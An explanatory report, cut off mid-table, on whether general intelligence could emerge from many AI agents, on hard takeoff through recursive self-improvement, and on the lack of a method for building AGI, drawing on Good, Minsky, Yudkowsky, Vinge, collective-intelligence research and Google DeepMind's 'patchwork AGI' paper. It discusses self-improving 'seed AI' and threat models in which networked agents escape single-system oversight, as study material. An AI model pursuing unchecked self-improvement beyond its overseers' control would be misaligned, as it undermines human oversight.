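# Collective Intelligence from Many AI Components, Hard Takeoff, and the Missing Method for General Intelligence

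## The three claims and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the ability of a machine to do roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers have argued since the first electronic computers about how such a machine might arrive and what would follow, and much of the argument is about three claims. The emergence claim is that general intelligence could arise from a system of many interacting AI programs, called components, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. The takeoff claim is that programs able to improve themselves could then advance too fast for society to react, which writers call a hard takeoff. The missing-method claim is that nobody yet knows a comprehensive method for building general intelligence, meaning a procedure that would produce it if followed.

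All three are decades old, and it is easy to run them together, partly because the same few people were early to state them.

### Some basic terms

Most current general-purpose AI systems are built around a language model. This is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the network on enormous amounts of text, measures how far off its predictions are, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then train the model further on tasks whose results they can grade. They don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they learn what a model can do largely by testing it. To compare models, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

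An agent is an AI system, usually with a language model inside it, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Since a trained model is a computer file, its owner can copy it exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows.

For AGI itself, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set the bar at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that clears it to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are. Their bar for artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is much higher. An ASI has to outperform large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually everything, so a program that only plays Go better than any human does not count. As an illustration they imagine tens of thousands of experts who work on a single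 problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that, perhaps ten times faster. (The 2010 limit closes a loophole. Experts with unlimited technology could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem.)

### Why the claims are independent

Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. If general intelligence emerged from several thousand specialised programs that different companies had connected for their own commercial reasons, it might still improve too slowly for a takeoff, because every upgrade could need new chips, long experiments and the consent of a dozen owners. A takeoff could also happen without a society of components, if one laboratory trained a single model that reached the human level and then redesigned its successors within weeks.

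All three claims could be true together, because general intelligence could emerge and then rapidly improve itself even if nobody knows how to build it. Natural selection produced general intelligence once without a method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, argues in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that the human line accumulated subsystems that had evolved for other reasons until evolution could stumble on general intelligence. Engineers could stumble on it too. It is just as coherent for all three claims to be false. Somebody might find a complete method tomorrow, the method might be for building one large model, and that model might be no better at improving itself than people are at improving people.

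The AI researcher J. S. Hall treated that last possibility as a matter of logic. If humans can eventually build an artificial intellect equal to their own, that intellect could then build another equal to itself. But it doesn't follow that either can keep improving without limit, because a mind might be able to reproduce its own level of intelligence without being able to go far beyond it.

Genewein and colleagues similarly separate the mechanisms. They list large collectives of agents and recursive improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems) as separate pathways from AGI to ASI that could run at the same time. The emergence claim, however, concerns an earlier step, whether AGI itself could arrive in pieces.

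The three claims are logically independent, but evidence for one can still bear on another. For instance, the less anyone understands about how to build general intelligence on purpose, the larger the share of the remaining routes to it that are unplanned.

### The intelligence explosion and the seed

The takeoff claim goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951) placed the threshold between a machine inferior to man and one superior to him at the point where the machine "could do its own programming". A decade later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) laid out a sequence of steps. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one at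 the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that an "explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than in any science before, would follow in 1978.

The widely quoted version came three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

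Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on a premise he did not state. If a machine can design a better machine, then a better machine is possible, but an explosion also requires each round of improvement to bring a large enough gain, soon enough, to outrun whatever makes the next round harder. Good came closest to arguing for this when he wrote that, once a machine of ordinary intellect was possible, he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He also defined ultraintelligence by comparing the machine with any single man, but large groups design machines, and a machine that beats every individual engineer might still add only modestly to what the whole profession does. The modern definition of ASI makes the comparison his argument needs, because it compares the machine with thousands of experts.

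In the 1962 essay, Good acknowledged that the intelligence explosion might not happen, because machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then retrieve information, translate and write uninspired poetry at great speed, but do little else. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field and later the best-known advocate of the idea that minds consist of many small parts, also believed that programs could come to improve themselves. He wrote about this in September 1966, in a passage that Scientific American reprinted in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky held that a program could improve itself substantially only if it partly understood how it solved problems and had some ability to recognise an improvement. He wrote that programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves,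 but that once this changed, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

Good's explosion starts with a machine already above the human level. Yudkowsky started the process at a lower level of intelligence. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence for the next redesign, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can rapidly create new infrastructure, by which he meant nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules.

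In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI becomes useful only when it already has some intelligence to apply, and that true recursive self-improvement comes only after it has achieved general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design. Until then, it can modify small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that programmers supply. He therefore rejected the idea that someone could get around the missing-method problem by writing a small program that improves itself and waiting. Most of the paper is about how to build general intelligence in the first place. On this account, the takeoff claim depends on somebody having solved the problem that the missing-method claim describes, or having got past it by accident.

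### Minds in parts and networks that wake up

The emergence claim came from work on a robot that stacked toy blocks. In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand to copy block structures. According to Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, a history and technical review of the theory, they found that no single method was enough. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge of what objects it was likely to meet. Moving, seeing and grasping took hundreds of small programs. Minsky and Papert concluded that intelligence in general must work this way. By 1977, in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky was describing the mind as an organised society of very simple "agents" that communicate.

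Minsky (1986) gave the full statement in his book *The Society of Mind*. In the *Prologue*, he asked how intelligence can emerge from nonintelligence, and answered that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". His agents are far smaller than those of current AI, and Singh compares them to a subroutine or a data structure. One kind, the K-line, only switches on a particular set of other agents. When the mind solves a problem, a K-line can record which agents were active, and switching it on later returns the mind to a configuration that worked. No agent in the set needs to understand the problem, and most agents are too simple even to understand each other's messages.

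Minsky held that the parts yield intelligence on the condition that they join "in certain very special ways". His theory therefore gives no reason to expect intelligence from just any collection of programs, and the difficulty lies in how to join them. Singh found that few people had tried to implement much of the theory despite the book's popularity, in part because Minsky had scattered the mechanisms through the text in fragments.

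Other writers took the step from one mind with many parts to many machines that become one mind. Good had already suggested in 1962 that machines could exchange information far faster than a human committee can talk, and that if the links were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent, close links between people and computers, biological improvement of the human brain, and large computer networks "(and their associated users)" that might "wake up". He thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list of projects and might reach superhuman intelligence first.

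The parenthesis matters because Vinge's network includes people. His evidence was that the discussion groups of Usenet, an early internet forum, already worked as a "group mind" that kept the world's computer systems from breaking down under their own complexity. This is a case of humans using good tools, so it is weak evidence about a network of programs alone. He also didn't explain how a network would wake. He was firmer about dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century, which had seven years left when Vinge wrote.

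Yudkowsky's 2002 paper contains an early and direct objection to the idea that general intelligence can emerge from a collection of specialists. He agreed with Minsky that a mind consists of many specialised subsystems, but he distinguished specialisation for internal functions from specialisation for outside tasks. The heart, for example, supplies oxygen to the body rather than specialising in a task such as chasing prey, and the body stops working without it. He argued that the subsystems of a mind are specialised as organs are, for internal functions on which all the others depend. He held that no sum of programs that each handle one outside task, such as chess or medical diagnosis, could duplicate general intelligence.

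This is a serious problem for a network of narrow commercial services, which are exactly the kind of specialists he thought hopeless. It is less of a problem for a network of current language-model agents. Singh warned readers not to picture Minsky's societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not. Language-model agents are closer to the people in that comparison, so less of the intelligence would have to emerge from their interactions. But a society of them would also be much weaker evidence that intelligence can come from mindless parts.

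### Rival designs and no standard one

The missing-method claim has no founding text and is more a description of how the field has developed. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky tried to summarise a subject that its leading journal already introduced as one of "many varied and independent efforts". The next year Allen Newell, another of the field's founders, held that a problem solver should be a "single personality" that wanders over its goals like an explorer and takes one context with it everywhere, which is nearly the opposite of the society of mind. In 1965 Good declined to choose a blueprint. He wrote that designers first needed to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, but he bet on vast artificial neural circuitry that would learn from experience through reinforcement, much as a child does.

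In 2002 Yudkowsky observed that for about fifty years researchers had kept proposing one key to intelligence, such as logic, parallelism or fuzziness, and that each had in turn been "tested and discarded". He called this habit physics envy. He was also struck by how little survived from one project to the next. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb and had produced unprecedented results, yet later systems hardly reused its design. Apparently even Lenat's next project, Cyc, did not reuse it. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed a design with five levels of organisation, from code up to deliberation, but it did not become the standard either.

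Minsky drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a late section of his book, he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle". If he was right, no single neat idea will provide a comprehensive method. Later developments have cast doubt on that view. Yudkowsky had classed neural networks as useful stand-alone tools that could be trained on many problems but were no substitute for a mind, yet the most general AI systems today are neural networks. Good's bet has held up better than the dates he predicted. Genewein and colleagues write that the likely architecture of a human-level AGI is more concrete than ever, though not certain.

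### AI in December 2026

AI agents now work alone or in large teams, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. AI has also proved famous open theorems. Genewein and colleagues list several results, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer. AI translated the roughly 500,000 lines of the programming tool Bun into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. Genewein and colleagues still do not call such systems AGI because they judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

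## What emergent collective intelligence means

A property of a whole is emergent when none of the parts has it and it arises from the way the parts interact. Taken literally, this definition covers almost everything. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, noted that file cabinets and decks of cards have many properties that no drawer or card has. Nobody finds these properties interesting, so philosophers and scientists usually add one of two very different conditions.

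### Weak and strong emergence

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern its parts but could be deduced from facts about the parts. He calls it strongly emergent if facts about it are "not deducible even in principle" from facts about the parts.

The usual illustration of weak emergence is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell stays alive only if two or three were. That is the whole rule, and it doesn't mention movement. Yet one pattern of five living cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, boils outwards and throws off gliders. Does it grow forever? The rule settles the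 answer, but the only known way to find out was to run the game and watch. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) built a more exact definition on cases like this. A system's state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the steps in order. This doesn't depend on human ignorance, because even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps. Chalmers thought emergence was partly psychological, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. On his account, the general intelligence of a network of programs would stop being emergent once engineers had learned to expect it, whereas on Bedau's it would stay emergent as long as there was no shortcut around the simulation.

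Strong emergence is much more contentious. Bedau called it "uncomfortably like magic" and found no thriving research programme that used it. Chalmers thought there was exactly one clear case, consciousness. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists almost always mean the weak kind by "emergence". The review *Emergence* (2025) suggests the same of physicists, although it names two, Ellis and Drossel, who argue that some states of matter are strongly emergent.

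The claim about AI needs only weak emergence. A network of AI components is a set of programs running on computers. Anyone who had all the programs, all the outside inputs and every random number could replay the run step by step, and the replay would be a derivation of whatever the network did. Weak emergence is enough even if consciousness is an exception, because general intelligence, as this field uses the term, is an ability to do tasks. Chalmers himself separated emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and a network could do every task a person can while the question of its consciousness stayed open.

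If a network's abilities are weakly emergent, they can be derived from its parts only by simulation, so nobody can forecast them from a list of the components. Somebody has to build the network and see what it does. Inspecting the parts therefore can't rule out general intelligence, but that is no reason to expect it. For example, Conway proved that gliders and a few other patterns in the Game of Life, suitably arranged, can carry out any computation. So if any program is generally intelligent, some arrangement of Life cells is too. But very few arrangements are, and someone or something has to find the right one. This is Minsky's condition that the parts must join in very special ways.

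### Beating the best member

Emergence says nothing about whether the result is any good. A traffic jam is emergent. For intelligence one also needs a standard, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, a study of an internet forum for AI agents, offer a simple one. A group shows collective intelligence when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here x is a task, fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone, and I is the pattern of interaction: which agents read which outputs, in what order, and which agent gives the final answer. The left side is the group's result under that pattern, and the right side is the best result any single member achieves alone. The comparison is with the best member because beating the average is too easy: a group of one expert and nine novices can do it just by letting the expert answer.

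The definition includes the pattern of interaction because the same ten agents may meet it under one pattern and fail it under another. Li and colleagues point out that agents who never read each other's output are just separate agents, however capable each is. They also require the group to succeed without a preset hierarchy or protocol, so their definition covers only spontaneous collective intelligence. Without that requirement, the inequality also applies to teams that somebody has organised.

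Li and colleagues apply the formula to scores over a whole set of questions, which is the more natural reading and the one this report uses from here on. If the formula were applied to each question separately, the group would have to beat whichever member did best on that question. On questions with a right and a wrong answer, it could then win only where every member alone was wrong. Li and colleagues also can't run every member of a forum of two million alone, so they use two of the strongest models behind its agents as a stand-in for the best member.

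A group can pass the best-member test just by using more computation. If ten agents each work on a problem for an hour and together beat the best of them working alone for an hour, the group has used ten times as much computation. The stricter equal-compute test therefore gives one agent as much computation as the whole group. That agent might think ten times longer, check its own work, or attempt the problem ten times and keep the attempt that looks best. If it does as well as the group, the gain came from the extra computation, and the interaction added nothing that a single agent couldn't have achieved with it.

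The emergence claim could survive a failed equal-compute test, because an inefficient network that did the whole range of human cognitive work would still be generally intelligent. But it would be hard to argue that a society of agents was the reason, or that general intelligence should be expected to come from a society first. The test also doesn't measure time. If ten agents working in parallel finish a task in an hour, a single agent with ten times the budget of each may need most of a day.

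### What voting can and cannot do

A group can be right more often than its best member by taking a majority vote, but this advantage is easily lost. Suppose three voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters this rises to 83.7%, and with eleven to about 92%.

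If the voters are instead right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the same sum gives 79.2%. That is slightly more than the three equal voters scored, but much less than the 90% the best member would score alone, because the two weaker voters outvote the strong one too often. Weighting the votes can't make the group better than its best member either. When the two weaker voters agree with each other against the strong one, the strong one is still more likely to be right, so the best weighting ignores them and scores exactly 90%. It would take six 60% voters, all in agreement, to justify overruling the 90% voter.

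Independence matters as much as ability. If the three voters at 70% always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time. If their errors coincide on half of the questions and are independent on the rest, the majority reaches 74.2%, which is half the gain from full independence. This is a problem for AI because ten copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

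A majority vote can only choose an answer that some member already has, whereas discussion can produce a new one. Suppose one agent knows how many games a basketball player plays in a year, another knows how many points she scores per game, and they are asked for her total over four years. Li and colleagues gave agents problems of this type. An agent that knows only one of these facts has to guess, so a vote would only choose among guesses, but an agent that reads what the others have written can calculate the total. The claim of emergence depends far more on members using each other's partial results than on voting.

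### Whether human groups have a general intelligence

The emergence claim concerns general ability, so it isn't enough for a group to beat its best member at one task, because the group may do very badly at the next. Psychologists have tried to measure general ability in groups of people. They started from the fact that individuals who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on most others. Factor analysis, a statistical method that accounts for many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities, yields one dominant factor in such tests, which psychologists call general intelligence.

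Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same thing in 699 people working in 192 groups. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The dominant factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five, the figures were 44% and 20%. For individuals, the dominant factor typically accounts for 30 to 50%. In the first study, the group factor, which they named c, also predicted how well a group played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

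The paper became famous because c seemed to depend so little on the members' own intelligence. It correlated at 0.15 with their average intelligence and at 0.19 with their cleverest member's. It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Other writers have since described the correlation with average intelligence as weaker than it was. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng et al., 2026) cites it as about zero, although the original 0.15 was small but statistically significant.

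Woolley and colleagues defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. Their measure of it, c, compares groups with one another, not with their own best members. A group could have the highest c and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* accordingly treats research on the "c-factor" and on "synergy" as separate streams.

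Crede and Howardson (2017), who were not part of the original team, re-analysed six published samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found that the general factor, c, explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that some groups had not tried very hard, which would make scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation and that their critics had misread the evidence. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then collected 14 studies and found that every attempt to reproduce c by researchers affiliated with Woolley had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. Around 80% of the studies were also too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably.

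In the same year, Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and reported strong support for a general factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro pointed out in *High-performing teams* (2024) that the team had pooled only its own studies and left out most of the unfavourable ones. In their own experiment, two factors fitted the data better than one, but with 29 groups this is weak evidence.

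The finding of a low correlation with members' intelligence looks weaker still. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of people problems that each had one correct solution, and the pairs' collective intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the members' individual intelligence. In 33 pairs, the joint score was well above the average of the two members' scores, though it was not compared with the better member's score. But pairs need little coordination, and coordination may matter more for the tasks in the 2010 study, most of which were more open-ended.

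Even the theory's defenders no longer use a single number to describe collective intelligence. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, best fits the data from the same 22 studies. How people work together seems to affect how well a group performs, which few of the critics deny, but nobody seems to have shown that a group's intelligence is independent of its members'. As evidence for emergence, the research has a more basic limit, because every group member was a person and so already had general intelligence. The experiments can show that interaction matters, but not that general intelligence emerges in a group whose members lack it.

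### Near neighbours

Of the several other things that go by similar names, averaging is the closest to emergent collective intelligence. A program that asks a model the same question a hundred times and reports the most common answer is taking a vote, so it can pass the best-member test. But the answers don't interact, and averaging is one of the first things a single agent would do with a larger budget, so it is the benchmark a society of agents has to beat.

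The word "experts" causes a second confusion. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which means the network contains numerous sub-networks and a small trained component passes each piece of text to a few of them. These sub-networks are called experts, but they are trained together for a single objective, and one taken out of the model can't do any job alone. They resemble the organs in Yudkowsky's comparison, so the model as a whole counts as one component.

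Orchestration, a designed scheme that divides a task among agents and combines their results, is harder to classify. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe systems such as ChatDev, which gives language-model agents roles in a software company, and debate schemes in which agents argue opposite sides and a judge agent picks the winner. Such a team may well beat its best member, but whether the result is emergent depends on the definition. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) counts even the intended function of a machine with fixed parts as the simplest type of emergence. In notes appended to his paper, Chalmers preferred to keep the word for complex function that comes from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. He thought an ordinary business program didn't qualify, because the programmer had supplied all the complexity in its organisation.

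Chalmers's reason is useful for AI. The more of the answer a designer builds into the scheme, the less is left to emerge. If an engineer works out which forty services a company needs and how they fit together, the engineer has solved much of the problem of general intelligence, and the agents are carrying out the solution. If the engineer supplies only a way to send messages and make payments, and the division of labour forms by itself, most of the solution comes from the interaction. Real systems will fall between these two cases, and the emergence claim doesn't strictly require the second. It does require that no component be generally intelligent, a condition that many orchestrated teams of strong models are close to violating.

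The "emergent abilities" of single language models are tasks at which small models fail and larger ones of the same design succeed. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites work on both sides, including a 2023 paper on whether they are "a mirage". Either way, they result from more training and a bigger network. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, therefore put abilities triggered by scale in a different class from the self-organisation of an ant colony, even though both can seem to appear only in large systems.

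Statistical tests can also detect emergence without measuring how well the group performs. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports strong evidence of emergence in groups of agents built on Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen3, and much weaker, mixed evidence in groups built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The same set-up can therefore produce emergence with one model and little or none with another. A group that shows emergence still needs the best-member test, because its agents can coordinate well on a bad answer.

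### Five test cases

**An ant colony** is the clearest example of a group that passes the best-member test. According to Lu and colleagues, an ant has about 250,000 neurons, far too few to represent the problem of finding the shortest route to food, yet the colony solves it. Ants lay a scent as they walk and prefer to follow scented paths. They can make more trips per hour on a shorter path, so more scent builds up there and more ants follow it, with no ant in charge. But the colony's abilities are narrow. Ten thousand ants have some 2.5 billion neurons, roughly as many as a dog, and a dog can learn many things that the colony can't. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the colony would do badly on an equal-compute test of general ability.

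A market is difficult to test because nobody gives it a task. A prediction market is easier to test. People trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price works as a forecast that one can compare with each trader's own. Such a market also addresses the problem of the voter who is right 90% of the time, since traders who have good reason to be confident can stake more money. The forecast emerges from the trades, and people design only the rules of trading. A market of this kind can be collectively intelligent even though it is only good at producing prices.

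An aircraft company easily outperforms its best member, since nobody could design and build an airliner alone. It does so mostly through orchestration by departments, managers and procedures. Its generality comes from the staff, who were general-purpose before they were hired. The example also shows why the equal-compute test is harsher for AI than for people. Companies exist largely because people are short of time and attention, and no engineer can work for ten thousand years. But giving a single AI agent a company's whole computing budget is a real option, at least until the work outgrows what the agent can keep track of. A society of agents therefore needs some other advantage over the single agent, such as speed, different information or different blind spots.

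Moltbook, the forum that Li and colleagues studied, is the opposite of the company because its agents can post and reply as they like and don't have to read anything. It failed the best-member test, so scale isn't enough, although failure is easier to find on a forum built for chatting. Moltbook also isn't purely a society of machines. Lu and colleagues found that 35% of the agents they profiled had verified Twitter/X accounts behind them, which they take as a sign of human operators. Vinge's waking network similarly included its users.

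The last case is a single model that debates with itself. It might write out an argument, attack it in the voice of a critic, and then decide, or two copies might exchange messages while a third judges. Researchers who write about "societies of thought" look for such exchanges inside the reasoning of single models. If each voice counts as a member, the debate may pass the best-member test, because the final answer can be better than any voice's first attempt. On the equal-compute test, however, the self-debating model counts as a single agent that spends more compute on thinking, which is what a society has to outperform. Unless the voices have different information or make different mistakes, they are like the three voters whose errors always coincide.

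## The argument that general intelligence could arise from many AI systems together

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, makes the fullest recent case that general intelligence could emerge from many AI systems together. It calls this possibility patchwork AGI, meaning general intelligence spread over a network of agents that each fall short of it. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility because most methods for testing and controlling AI assume a single system with a single developer, and could miss general intelligence that first appears in a network.

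### The patchwork argument

The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Skills are unevenly spread. No agent has all the abilities that people have, and different agents lack different ones.
2. Specialists are cheaper than one model that does everything, so businesses will keep many kinds of agent in use.
3. Shared protocols let agents find and hire one another.
4. The network may therefore cover the full range of human tasks before any single member does.

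Tomašev and colleagues cite as evidence of uneven skills that models reason at PhD level on hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They also note that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That figure is already out of date, since agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Scaffolding, the code that controls what a model does and in what order, also makes skills uneven. Scaffolding for one field usually makes the model follow steps that suit that field, which can make the agent worse at everything else.

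The Model Context Protocol already connects models to data and tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents send each other requests. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains difficult, but it could become dense very quickly if connecting them takes almost no effort.

A network that can reliably pass each task to whichever member is best at it will never do worse than that member, so general intelligence can't arrive in such a network later than in its best agent. How much the conclusion matters depends on how much earlier it arrives. If the network gets there five years earlier, most preparation for AGI is preparation for the wrong kind of system, but if it gets there a week earlier, the hypothesis is true and hardly matters. The three premises don't establish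 how long the gap would be.

### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with four agents producing a report on a company's finances. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues stipulate that none of the four agents could have produced the analysis alone.

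This example illustrates a division of labour well, but it is weak evidence that general intelligence can emerge from one. Agent B can search and Agent D can run code because somebody gave them those tools. A single current agent with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could do the whole job. Each of the four agents is limited mostly by its access to tools, which is much easier to supply than ability.

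The example also leaves the hardest part to Agent A, which has to identify the parts of a financial analysis and the agents that can supply each one. The chain has five steps, counting A's division of the work and its final summary. If each step is right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the report is right only 77% of the time. A patchwork AGI would have to build an equally good chain, with checks, for a divorce settlement, a school timetable, and thousands of other jobs that nobody had planned for.

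### Services, collectives and societies

Comprehensive AI Services is an earlier version of the idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would look more like a growing collection of services than a mind. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. The collection becomes general when it covers enough tasks and includes services that develop new ones.

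Drexler pictured this as tiling a space. Each task is a point described by a long list of numbers, and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile. The system works out where each request lies and looks up the nearest services. This kind of search was already practical in 2019, when an algorithm that Alibaba used to recommend products could find the hundred nearest points among more than ten million in milliseconds. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower, broader service, which trains a new system for it. If that fails, AI research services look for new network designs and training methods.

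This directly answers Yudkowsky's objection that no sum of specialists can amount to general intelligence, because Drexler's collection can produce a specialist that it lacks. But the difficulty then lies in building the services that produce the specialists. A system that can take any unfamiliar task and build something competent to do it already has much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler accepted this in a heading, "General intelligence is equivalent to general capability development". He expected this ability to be spread over many narrower research services, with people supplying the basic insights for some time.

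In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted Drexler's model with a group whose members are each generally intelligent and much alike, and may start as copies of a single AGI. Ngo compared this group with humanity as chimpanzees might see it. Humans were able to take over the world because millions of them accumulated a culture, though no single human was clever enough to do it alone. Ngo thought a single mind would be more efficient than a group. He guessed that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A group's advantage is that it can reorganise itself, which is far easier than redesigning a brain.

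One commenter on the essay doubted that there is a clear line between one AI and many, and proposed a test. If you cut every cable between two sets of computers and both sides still behave as if they were pursuing goals, there were two AIs. By this test, the financial team is several AIs, while a single neural network running across many chips is one.

Genewein and colleagues also start with members that are already AGIs, and ask whether enough of them could add up to a superintelligence. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea of a group agent, whose beliefs and aims can differ from those of its members. For example, suppose three agents have to decide whether a company owes damages, which it does only if a contract was valid and the company broke it. One agent thinks both are true. Another thinks the contract was valid but the company kept to it, and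 the third thinks the company broke an invalid contract. A majority believes the contract was valid, and a majority believes the company broke it. If the group votes on these two points and draws the conclusion, it holds that the company owes damages, although two of its three members disagree.

A fully automated company could be a group agent in this sense. A market is a less obvious case because it has prices but no aims. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a patchwork AGI could arise in either a company or a market. Group agency is also different from intelligence, since the three agents' joint verdict may be bad.

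Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go furthest in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that intelligence has always been social. In their view, primate intelligence grew with group size, and language, writing and law then let knowledge accumulate across generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, and they call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". They find the same pattern inside single AI models. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out before answering contains debates between different perspectives. Training that rewarded only correct answers made such debate more common, and they credit it with the models' better results on hard problems. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents.

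The debates are evidence that an exchange between perspectives helps reasoning, but one model produced both sides, so they don't show that the exchange needs many systems. The historical cases and the psychologists' experiments on groups are both limited as evidence because the group members already had general intelligence; the scribe, for example, could have left his accounts and learned to fish.

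The five proposals differ on three points:

| Proposal | Are the members generally intelligent? | Does anyone design the whole? | Are people part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | No | Not necessarily, and they worry most about the unplanned case | Possibly, for narrow jobs |
| Drexler | No, each service has a bounded task | Yes, developers build and combine the services | Yes, they set goals and guide development |
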